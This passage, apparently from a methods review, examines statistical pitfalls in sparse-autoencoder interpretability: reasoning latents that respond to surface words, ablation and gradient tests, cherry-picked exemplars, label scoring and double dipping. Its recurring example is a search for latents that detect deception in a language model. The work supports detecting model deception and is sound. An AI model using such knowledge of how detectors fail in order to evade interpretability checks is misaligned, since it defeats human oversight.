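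Neural Effect Search is less well suited to a deception search than to a trial. A trial assigns the treatment at random, so any difference between the groups comes from the treatment or from luck. Researchers don't assign deception to prompts at random, and deceptive prompts also differ from honest ones in topic, tone and vocabulary. Each of these differences can count as a separate effect with its own latent. The procedure could shorten the list to one latent for each difference, but it could not identify which latent corresponded to deception.

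### Latents for reasoning that respond to words

Ma and colleagues tried to separate a behaviour from the words that go with it. Their main experiments tested seven combinations of model and layer, from three language models, on two collections of reasoning text, making 14 configurations. Three more models and two alternative ways of ranking latents brought the total to 22. The two collections were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions. They compared these with ordinary web text, taking 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens from each source.

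For each configuration, the analysis kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's *d*, provided they also passed a Bonferroni-corrected test at 0.01. Their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations. With 2,000 passages and 16,384 latents, the largest *d* expected by chance is only about 0.2, so chance cannot explain these results.

The researchers then found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent in the reasoning text and inserted a few, usually three, into passages of web text. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without. They argued that if a latent tracked reasoning, a stray "wait" or "therefore" in unrelated text should not activate it much.

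| Effect of the insertion on the latent | Share of the 1,400 candidates | Range across the 14 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Large (*d* of 0.8 or more) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

The main result, that inserted tokens activate 45–90% of the latents, combines the first three rows. In two of the additional models, both from the Gemma 2 family, the total was 43–56% and most effects were small.

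For latents that did not respond to insertions, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what each latent detected from its most activating tokens and passages. It then wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the latent and paraphrases of reasoning passages that should not. A passage without reasoning counted as a success if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed close to zero. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind of text per round, and stopped once it had three successes of each.

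None of the 248 latents the researchers tested in the 14 main configurations (up to 20 in each) survived, nor did any of the 117 they tested in the three additional models. One latent, for example, was active when a narrator worked out how to share sweets between friends, but inactive on an impersonal solution to the same kind of division problem. It was also active when someone planned how to assemble a bookshelf. Gemini concluded that the latent detected a first-person style of planning.

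### Why sparsity may favour recurring words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might pick up the words and miss the reasoning. Suppose reasoning passages share one stable element, such as the word "wait", which always adds the same direction to the model's activations. Suppose also that the rest of what makes them reasoning varies between passages and is spread thinly over many directions.

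The sparsity penalty discourages activity in every latent. In a simplified model, it subtracts a fixed amount from each activation and sets the activation to zero if nothing is left. This shrinks a single strong activation slightly but eliminates many weak ones, even if they add up to the same strength.

Suppose the word contributes an activation of 1, the varied part also has a total length of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each activation. The word keeps 0.7, but each of the other directions typically has a strength of about 0.1, so only about one in 370 exceeds 0.3 on a given passage. Even though the dictionary contains every direction it needs, the autoencoder recovers on average about 0.04% of the squared length of the varied part, compared with 49% for the word. Ma and colleagues prove that the recovered share shrinks exponentially as the number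 of directions grows, and derive a similar limit for TopK autoencoders.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. In the theoretical model, the varied part averages out to zero, so the word is all that reasoning passages have in common. If a language model represented "this is a step in an argument" as a single direction, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The mathematics shows how sparsity would affect a representation spread thinly over many directions, but whether language models represent reasoning that way is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

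### How strict the test was

Ma and colleagues counted a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it was active on reasoning, inactive on text that merely used the same phrases, and stable when the reasoning was rephrased. Few detectors of any kind would meet all three criteria. The word "therefore" is evidence that an argument is under way, so a latent that tracked reasoning might respond slightly to it, and a *d* of 0.2 was enough to disqualify the latent. The line between reasoning and non-reasoning is also debatable. Working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf involves some reasoning, but they counted a passage about this as a false positive.

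The insertion test also involves multiple comparisons. Ma and colleagues tried eight ways of inserting tokens, such as putting them at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified each latent by whichever had the strongest effect. Chance does not seem to be the problem here, because with 500 passages in each group, a method with no real effect would reach a *d* of 0.2 less than once in 1,000 tries. Even with eight tries per latent, fewer than one latent in 100 should be misclassified by chance.

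However, because the researchers chose the strongest effect, the percentage is the share of latents that at least one insertion method can activate, and trying more methods can raise it but not lower it. The control passages also had no insertions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the particular tokens mattered. Inserting the top tokens for a different latent would have shown how much of the effect any three out-of-place words could produce.

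Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed three successes, so the test shows that counterexamples exist, not how common they are. A latent that sometimes activates on other text could still be useful for detecting reasoning. Running the same procedure on a detector that people already trust, such as a classifier trained to recognise reasoning across many styles, would help. If Gemini could find counterexamples to that detector too, the result of zero out of 248 would be weaker evidence against the latents.

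Even at face value, zero successes in 248 tests is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, and a search succeeds if it finds just one good latent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out latents that mix cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents.

Their steering experiment adds little evidence. They amplified three latents by adding twice each one's maximum activation, and they describe the changes in accuracy as modest at most. But on a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% when they amplified one latent and to 20.2% when they amplified another. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so an intervention this strong probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

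A comparison that does not depend on the strict definition gives better evidence. In the Gemma 3 models, the researchers compared the 100 latents selected using mathematics problems with the 100 selected using general questions at the same layer. Between 11 and 32 latents appeared in both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, but the lists should have overlapped much more if the rankings mostly reflected reasoning in general. Most of the selected latents seem to depend on the kind of text the researchers chose.

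### Removing a latent to test its role

Changing the text through insertions and paraphrases shows what activates a latent. To test whether the model uses the latent, researchers change the latent itself. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports how often a strong association predicts the result of that change.

The researchers trained four autoencoders on two small Pythia models, with 6,144 or 8,192 latents each. They divided 1,200 sequences of Wikipedia text into three parts: 60% to train the autoencoders, 20% to assign a concept to each latent, and 20% to test whether the latent affected that concept. This kept the test from reusing the examples that had suggested the concept. A latent's "concept" was simply the next token that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, when the latent was active:

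$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{next token is } C \mid \text{latent active})}{P(\text{next token is } C)}$$

A latent needed an enrichment above 4 to pass. For each autoencoder, the researchers also scored four null features that should fail: a random direction, a real latent's direction with its entries shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active. All 16 failed, with scores of 1.2 or less.

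This result offers limited reassurance because the noisy copies were easy cases. The real latents behind them had scores of 137 to 187, and the noise removed nearly all of that. The paper acknowledges that the set of null features "tests little". In an earlier version of the experiment, which defined concepts differently, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed.

The researchers then selected the 150 most enriched latents from each autoencoder, 600 in total. They dropped 191 because their concept was too rare in the third and last part of the text. Of these, 118 shared one concept, the second half of the name "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article in the second part and never in the third. About a fifth of the 600 latents therefore scored highly because of one article. Another four had no suitable control, leaving 405.

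For each of these, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token, both where that token was the concept and elsewhere. They counted the latent as supported if predicting the concept became harder and the difference was large compared with its standard error:

$$S = \frac{\text{increase in loss on the concept} - \text{increase in loss elsewhere}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96$$

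Removing any active latent disturbs the model somewhat, so the test compared each enriched latent with three controls from the same autoencoder. The controls were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with a different concept. Overall, 45% of the enriched latents passed the test, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The pass rate for enriched latents ranged from 24% to 58% across the four autoencoders.

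The figure for the controls is so low partly because the researchers required a majority of the three controls to pass. With one control per latent, the rate was 2%, about what chance alone would produce at this threshold. Enriched latents still passed far more often than controls, so enrichment does carry information about what a latent does. Greater enrichment raises the rate only slightly. Among the ten most enriched latents in each autoencoder, the test supported 55%.

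### What a failed test means

More than half of the enriched latents failed the test. They may not have the role their concept suggests, or the test may have missed it. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers ran positive controls with directions that should affect the concept. They calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the model's preference for the concept token, then removed the activity along it.

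In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive-control directions. In the larger model, removing a direction often hurt the concept less than it hurt other tokens, the opposite of the intended effect. This happened 93% of the time at one layer, so the positive controls could not validate the test there. On the smaller model alone, the test supported 40% of the enriched latents and none of the control latents.

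The 90% detection rate on the positive controls may not apply to ordinary latents. The researchers chose each control direction for its influence on the concept, so these effects are about the easiest to detect. They also kept only the layers where removal rarely had the wrong effect, which favours a high detection rate. Ordinary latents may have weaker effects that the test often misses, or the model may have other latents that do the same job when one is removed.

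More latents passed when the researchers instead activated them in places where they were normally inactive. This improved the model's prediction of the concept for 65% of the 405 latents, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the removal test. Counting a latent as supported if it passed either test raises the total to 70%, but this gives each latent two chances to pass, and the activation test had no matched controls. The remaining 30% were strongly associated with their concepts but passed neither test.

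These results come from an unusually favourable case. The "concept" was the next token, so a latent associated with it was already closely related to what the model was about to output. A label like "deception" covers many possible outputs, so a researcher would have to decide which change in the model's behaviour should count as support.

After seeing a first result, the researchers revised parts of their analysis, including the data split, the definition of a concept and the method of removal. The overall conclusion did not depend on these changes, since the first version had supported 46% of enriched latents and 7% of controls.

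### Why association does not determine an effect

We can use prompts to observe how a model behaves at the activations they produce, but an intervention moves the activations to other values. Guo and colleagues prove that associations, however precise, may not constrain the result of an intervention at all.

Suppose a researcher has activations x₁, x₂ and so on from a set of prompts, along with the model's output F(x) for each. Take a direction **v** at right angles to every difference between these activations, and imagine a second model whose output is

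$$F^*(x) = F(x) + \mathbf{v} \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero for every prompt in the set, so the two models give the same outputs, and every correlation, significance test and probe gives the same result. But if the researcher adds a steering vector **u** to the activations, the second model's output changes by an extra **v** · **u**. Unless **u** lies entirely within the directions in which the observed activations differ, one can choose **v** to make this extra change any size, positive or negative. The associations are the same for every choice of **v**, so they cannot determine the effect of steering.

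This matters most when there are few prompts. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most eleven comparable prompts. Eleven points can differ in at most ten independent directions, while activations have thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those ten directions. A larger set of prompts would cover more directions and leave less room for the second model.

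Associations can mislead even when the directions are covered. Guo and colleagues break the error of a linear probe's prediction into three parts:

- The model's response may be curved, so that the slope of a line fitted across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity at each prompt.
- The probe may pick up things that vary together, while the intervention changes only one of them. Their example of two variables that are always equal belongs here.
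- The size of the change may go with the model's sensitivity to it. Removing a latent changes the activations most on the prompts where it is most active, and those may also be the prompts where it matters most.

The probes greatly overstated the effects of steering. For latents selected by an association-based method, the model's average sensitivity to steering was typically 3–5% of what the probe implied. For latents selected for their large probe coefficients, the effect the probe implied was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step.

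Another method uses the model's *gradient*, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change predicts the effect of that intervention on that prompt. When Guo and colleagues removed single latents, this prediction had the correct sign far more often than the probe's did.

| Model | Correct sign from the gradient | Correct sign from the probe |
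|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes read only the last token of the prompt. If a latent was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted that as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30–37% of the latents from the association-based method had a noticeable predicted effect from the gradient but almost none from the probe. The comparison therefore counts both wrong directions and missed activity on earlier tokens as failures, so a score below the 50% expected from a coin toss does not show that the probes usually predicted the wrong direction. Probes that averaged over token positions fixed most of the second problem but still overstated the effects.

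The gradient also has a non-statistical advantage because it comes from the same model and prompt as the intervention it predicts. It works as long as the model responds roughly in proportion to the change. When the researchers steered with a latent's maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the correct sign of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most latents.

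### Ranking latents by their effects

These results suggest ranking latents by their predicted effects instead of their associations. Guo and colleagues tried this, choosing up to ten latents per task using some prompts and removing those latents on others. In every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The gradient also did better on average than the more elaborate association-based method they had used to select candidates in three of the four models.

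Ranking latents by effect is still a search over the dictionary. One gradient calculation per prompt estimates the effect of every latent at that layer, so a researcher can score 34 million latents almost as easily as ten. Unlike a correlation, an intervention is repeatable, because removing the same latent on the same prompt gives the same result each time. But the result still depends on which prompts were chosen, and a latent may happen to matter on the 50 prompts tested and have no consistent effect on others.

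The earlier calculation applies here too. Suppose each of 16,384 latents raises the probability of a deceptive answer on some prompts and lowers it on others, with a true average effect of zero. Over 50 prompts, the largest measured average would be about four standard errors from zero, or more than half the standard deviation across prompts. Someone who saw only that latent would think it had a clear effect. The same corrections apply, including the e-value tests that Khera used on ablations.

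An effect that survives such a correction could still be confounded. Some latents are active almost everywhere, and removing one of them may damage all of a model's answers, including deceptive ones. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) guards against this with a rule that would also suit language models. The paper calls a latent causal only if its effect is large enough, specific to the concept, and larger than the effect of changing control latents that are active about as often. It also excludes latents that are active so often that removing them harms the reconstruction in general.

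The choice of outcome can reintroduce the original confound. If a researcher measures deception by the probability of the reply "I have no secret", removing the latent for the word "secret" may lower that probability on every prompt. The effect would be large, specific to that reply and much greater than the effect of removing matched controls, even though the latent represents the word rather than deception.

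## Cherry-picked examples and the labels put on them

A dictionary is too large to print in full, so most papers show a few latents, each with a name and a handful of passages on which it is active. The choice of latents affects what readers conclude about the dictionary, and the choice of passages affects what they conclude about each latent. Either choice can mislead readers even when every latent and passage is genuine.

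### What one good latent proves

An *exemplar* is a single latent used to represent what a dictionary contains. The most famous is the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which Templeton and colleagues found in their 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic put a public demo based on it, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours in May 2024. The latent is easy to find because it is the most active one on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next most active latents include ones for the word "bridge" in several languages and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

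Templeton and colleagues first tested *specificity*, meaning whether the bridge is present when the latent is active. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations matched the description very well, but weaker ones matched less well, and some were on text about other San Francisco landmarks.

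They found it harder to measure *sensitivity*, which is whether the latent is active when the bridge is present. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. The latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. When they fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

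This is strong evidence that the dictionary contains at least one latent closely tied to a recognisable concept, but not evidence of how many others are as clear. The results for this latent would be the same whether all 12 million or so live latents were equally clear or this were the only one. Templeton and colleagues say that they chose their detailed examples because the interpretations were straightforward, and that the examples are not representative.

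Estimating how common clear latents are requires a random sample. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen latents are clear, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 60% and 79%, however large the dictionary is. But a sample of 100 can easily miss rare latents. Even if none of the 100 tracks deception, up to about 3% of the dictionary still might, or 360,000 latents in a dictionary of 12 million.

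### A random sample and a blinded rater

Bricken and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in 2023. They first studied four latents in detail, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text), which they said they had cherry-picked to be easier to analyse. Then they examined how interpretable the other latents were.

One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored randomly chosen latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, the team divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal bands, and Jermyn judged whether the text in a band fitted the overall interpretation. He scored 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

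This supports a claim about typical latents that no number of exemplars could support. But the sample excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were dead or almost never active. Bands from the same latent are also not independent, so the effective sample is closer to 162 than to 412. Finally, equal bands overrepresent strong activations, because most activations are usually weak, so the median band can be easy to interpret even if the median activation is not.

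Templeton and colleagues similarly compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write descriptions and predict activations from them. The latents again did significantly better. Beating neurons is a modest standard, however, since neurons were so hard to interpret that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Reading only the strongest activations

How specific the Arabic latent looks depends on which activations are examined. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of those on which the latent is active. The share is 98% among its strong activations and 25% among its weakest. Someone who read only the passages with the strongest activations would think the latent responds almost exclusively to Arabic script. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, though, so the weakest activations are far from random.

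The specificity test is therefore compatible with the earlier complaint that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model most, so a name that fits those is the most useful. That is a good reason to name a latent after its strongest activations when the purpose is to steer the model.

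Naming a latent after its strongest activations is less convincing when a search selected the latent. Many scores, including the frequency ratio, count a latent as active whenever it is above zero, so weak activations can put it at the top of the ranking. The researcher then names it after the passages that activate it most strongly in some large collection of text. A latent might rank first because it is weakly active on polite evasions in the deceptive prompts, and get the name "fraud" because its strongest activations elsewhere are on news about swindlers. The name would describe different activations from the ones that produced the ranking, even though it would seem to confirm the search.

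The label also depends on which collection of text the examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia text, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of coats and briefcases. Each list suggested a clear but different interpretation. On average, the neurons they examined had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

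To find out how easily such patterns arise, two annotators read sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or sentences chosen at random. The annotators did not know whether a set came from the top of a ranking.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
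| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions did as well as neurons, so a coherent list doesn't show that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near each other and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the topic changes with the dataset. People's tendency to see patterns explains the last row, where at least one annotator found something in common in about half of the random sets.

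Some of BERT's directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Of about 700,000 neuron-word pairs, about 13,000 (1.9%) followed a steady trend in all four datasets. If the order of the fifths were random, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Many of the words were common ones such as "can" and "is", so the consistent directions may reflect grammar more than topics.

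BERT's neurons, unlike latents, have a nonzero value on nearly every sentence, so the same percentages may not apply to a dictionary of latents. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found a related problem with latents. Labels written from a latent's top examples mostly reflected one or a few languages and missed weaker activations in others.

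### Treating a label as a prediction

A label is a hypothesis that, on text nobody has checked yet, the latent will be active where the description fits and inactive where it doesn't. Templeton and colleagues tested one latent by hand. It was active on a misspelled variable in a Python program, so it might have detected Python bugs or typos in general. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, which ruled out Python bugs, and inactive on a typo in English prose, which ruled out typos in general. Further tests with division by zero and invalid inputs led them to the broader label "code error".

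For a whole dictionary, language models do the testing. Paulo and colleagues use two main methods:

- In *detection*, a model reads the label and some passages and judges which passages activate the latent.
- In *fuzzing*, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

A label can fail either test by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group that developed these methods, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would accept too many passages, while "stop after don't" would miss some. A common score for both kinds of error is balanced accuracy:

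$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\big(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected}\big)$$

Guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels, and the human ratings agreed fairly well with the scores from fuzzing (rank correlation 0.69) and detection (0.59).

A high score can still exaggerate how well a label would work on ordinary text, where active passages are rare. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, and a model using the label classifies 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones as active. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925, but in 10,000 ordinary passages it would classify about 500 inactive passages as active, along with at most one that really is.

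Random inactive passages are also easy to reject, because most have nothing to do with the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder passages, where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. It uses passages from different articles to write and to test the labels, and has two language models test each other's labels.

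Another approach is to have a model write new passages that fit the label and check whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of labels failed this test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and their labels. Passages written from this label did not activate the latent, because it responded specifically to the programming language Dart. Another latent was labelled as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

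A label can score well on existing text even if new passages that match it don't activate the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight latents with labels that scored above 0.9 but that were never activated by matching new passages. For three of the eight, the problem may be the new passages, which began immediately with the text meant to activate the latent.

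### Scores for the wrong label

Researchers can test how much of a score depends on the label by giving the scorer a label from a different latent. Chen (2026) did this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* and also asked how well a rule could score without any label.

Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. The site had cropped each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation nearly always fell on the ninth token. In inactive passages, the ninth token was almost never marked. A rule that accepted a passage whenever its ninth token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838.

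Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, still above the models' average, but would win in only 523 of 1,001 scoring runs.

The models do not seem to have used this shortcut. The three tested were each given 11 active passages in which the ninth token was unmarked, and each accepted nine or ten of them. Chen also did not find that the shortcut changed which latents scored best, although that test covered only 49 latents and one scorer. Still, a score of 0.838 is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule can beat it without reading the label.

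Comparing correct labels with wrong ones gave more encouraging results. Chen cut new passages at random places, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activation of every token. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when Jev had the correct label, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So the labels contain real information about the latents, but they are far from complete, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

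Tests with newly written passages need the same control. In *SAE-Audit*, a passage counted as a success if it raised a latent's activation above half of its maximum on example passages. Passages written for a different latent's name succeeded 2–4% of the time for latents, but 36–66% of the time for neurons and random directions, because these are active on almost any text. Without the control, a neuron with a meaningless name could appear to pass about half the time.

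Even a label that passes these tests may be weak evidence of what the model has learned, because latents from random networks and from the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues also score well. The scores are still somewhat informative about the autoencoder, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that latents that recur when the autoencoder is retrained tend to score higher.

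### When a striking example is enough

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn give the strongest defence of picking examples. They argue that some observations have too much structure to be noise or a fault of the instrument. Robert Hooke needed no significance test when he saw cells through a microscope. His drawings would be just as convincing if he had looked at hundreds of other things, found nothing interesting and never reported them.

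Olah and Jermyn also think that statistics can be premature in a young field, because nobody yet knows which quantities are worth measuring. In their own work, a change to how autoencoders are trained looked promising on summary statistics until they examined the latents. Chen's results support this, since nobody could have found the ninth-token shortcut from the scores alone.

An example chosen from a large search is stronger evidence when its structure is too unlikely for the search to have turned up by chance. Choosing the best of 34 million latents can turn up a coincidence about as unlikely as 25 heads in a row, because 2²⁵ is about 34 million. No feasible search would turn up something as unlikely as 1,000 heads in a row, and the structure of Hooke's cells is that kind of unlikely. But a search through 34 million latents could easily turn up one that separates 50 prompts fairly well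 by chance, especially since it was selected for that property.

A list of top passages is harder to judge because the passages are not independent and the reader chooses the pattern after seeing them. If the passages were independent and one in 100 was about fraud, the probability that all ten in a list were about fraud would be 10⁻²⁰, and such a list would be very unlikely to appear by chance even among 34 million latents. In the BERT experiment, even random directions had coherent lists because similar sentences lie close together, so the pattern was real but did not come from the direction. Choosing the pattern afterwards also makes a match of some kind much more likely than a match with a topic named in advance.

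Olah and Jermyn anticipate part of this objection. They discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network. These maps can look intricate simply because they reproduce the picture's outlines. Olah and Jermyn say researchers must consider every other possible source of the structure before crediting it to the network. They also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

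The Golden Gate Bridge latent meets their standard well. A researcher can find it with a single English phrase, but it is also active on sentences in other scripts and on photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Shared words cannot explain this wider activity, and neither can selection, because the search did not select for it. Five passages about swindlers would not be enough to show that a latent represents deception, but the evidence would be similarly convincing if the latent were also active on lies in several languages and on kinds of deception absent from the original prompts.

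The defence also applies only to claims that something exists. Hooke's drawings were good evidence that cork has cells, but to learn what share of materials have cells, he would have had to count the specimens in which he saw none.

### Reporting the search behind an example

A reader can judge an exemplar much better with a short account of where it came from. For the hypothetical deception search, it might look like this:

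| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Latents searched | 16,384 in one dictionary, of which 5,000 were active on at least five prompts |
| Latents read | The top 100 by Cohen's *d*, of which 12 received a label related to deception and one appears in the paper |
| Random sample | 50 live latents, labelled and scored in the same way |
| Activation range | Passages from ten equal bands, with the share of all activations that falls in each |
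| Label score | Detection score with the correct label, with another latent's label and for the best rule that uses no label |
| Failures | Seven of the 12 labels failed on new passages, and steering with the chosen latent had no clear effect |

The share of activations in each band matters because a band near the maximum may contain less than 1% of them. The number of latents read also matters, because researchers with 12 labels out of 100 can still choose among them. If each of the 12 independently had a 10% chance of passing some further test by luck, at least one would pass 72% of the time.

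Some researchers have reported more than hand-picked examples. Bricken and colleagues published every latent in their dictionary and invited readers to browse them in random order. Templeton and colleagues looked for a latent for each London borough and found one for only about 60% of them, although Claude could name them all.

Paulo and colleagues printed the labels of randomly selected latents that were active on a sentence from their text collection. One label, "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue", scored 0.90 on detection and 0.82 on fuzzing. Another, for nouns referring to people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68 and 0.56. A reader who had seen only the Golden Gate Bridge latent would probably not expect a label as broad and low-scoring as the second.

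## Fresh prompts and criteria fixed in advance

A latent that ranks first by luck on one set of prompts is unlikely to rank first again on a new set. Researchers can therefore choose latents with one set, the *discovery prompts*, and test them on a separate set, the *confirmation prompts*. This works even if they don't know how the latents depend on one another.

### Why the winning score is too high

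A latent's measured score is its true score plus sampling error. Because latents are ranked by this sum, those at the top usually have positive errors, and their measured scores are too high on average. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 34 million latents correlates with deception on 50 discovery prompts, and keeps the top 20. Unrelated latents alone could fill that list by chance, with correlations of about 0.64 to 0.70. A latent whose true correlation is 0.5 would make the list only if it measured at least about 0.64, which is about 0.14 too high. A stricter p-value threshold would make the overestimate larger, because it would raise the correlation needed to pass. On new prompts, that latent's correlation will average 0.5, while those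 of the unrelated latents will average zero.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they pick the most responsive parts of a brain scan and then analyse those parts using the same scan. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) and show how much it can distort a result.

In their first example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. The results were equally good when they replaced the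 scans with random numbers.

They then repeated the analysis, using independent data to select the voxels. Accuracy fell to the 50% expected by chance for both the random numbers and the task, so the original task finding was spurious. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant, but the original figure had been inflated.

The voxels were chosen using data that included the test set, even though the classifier was never trained on that set. A researcher who ranks latents on all the available prompts, trains a probe on half of them and tests it on the other half makes the same mistake.

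Correcting for multiple comparisons does not prevent the bias that comes from selecting and testing on the same data. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper family-wise correction. The region was real, but voxels whose signals happened to be high during A were more likely to fall inside its measured boundary. When they then compared A with B in the same data, a test at the 0.05 level found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations.

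The equivalent for latents would be to select those that are more active on lies than on honest answers, then use the same prompts to conclude that they respond more to lies than to honest mistakes. If a latent happens by chance to be unusually active on those particular lies, that inflates the difference in both comparisons.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

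Selecting prompts can cause a similar bias. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons grouped by their activity before a treatment, where those that started low seem to rise afterwards. Suppose a model deceives half the time on every prompt. A researcher runs each prompt ten times, keeps those with at least eight deceptive answers, and reruns them with a latent removed. The deception rate will fall to about 50% even if the latent does nothing. Rerunning the same prompts with the latent intact would show the same drop.

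### Testing twenty finalists

To avoid double dipping, the researcher tests the 20 finalists on 100 confirmation prompts. Bonferroni's threshold for 20 tests is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which requires a correlation of about 0.30. Across 100 prompts, an unrelated latent's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A chance match that scored 0.70 on the discovery prompts will therefore usually score between −0.2 and 0.2 on the confirmation prompts. If all 20 finalists are chance matches, the expected number of passes is 0.05.

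The researcher divides the 5% significance threshold by 20 rather than 34 million because the search ended before the confirmation prompts were used. If the confirmation prompts are independent of the discovery prompts, the Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% for any list of 20 latents the search might have produced, and therefore on average over all such lists. With a correction for 34 million latents, a latent would need a correlation of about 0.55 on the same 100 prompts to be significant.

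The drawback of the lower threshold is that a real latent must first make the list. The table gives the probability of finding a single real latent among 34 million unrelated ones with 150 prompts in total. It uses Fisher's approximation, which assumes independent prompts and roughly normal activations.

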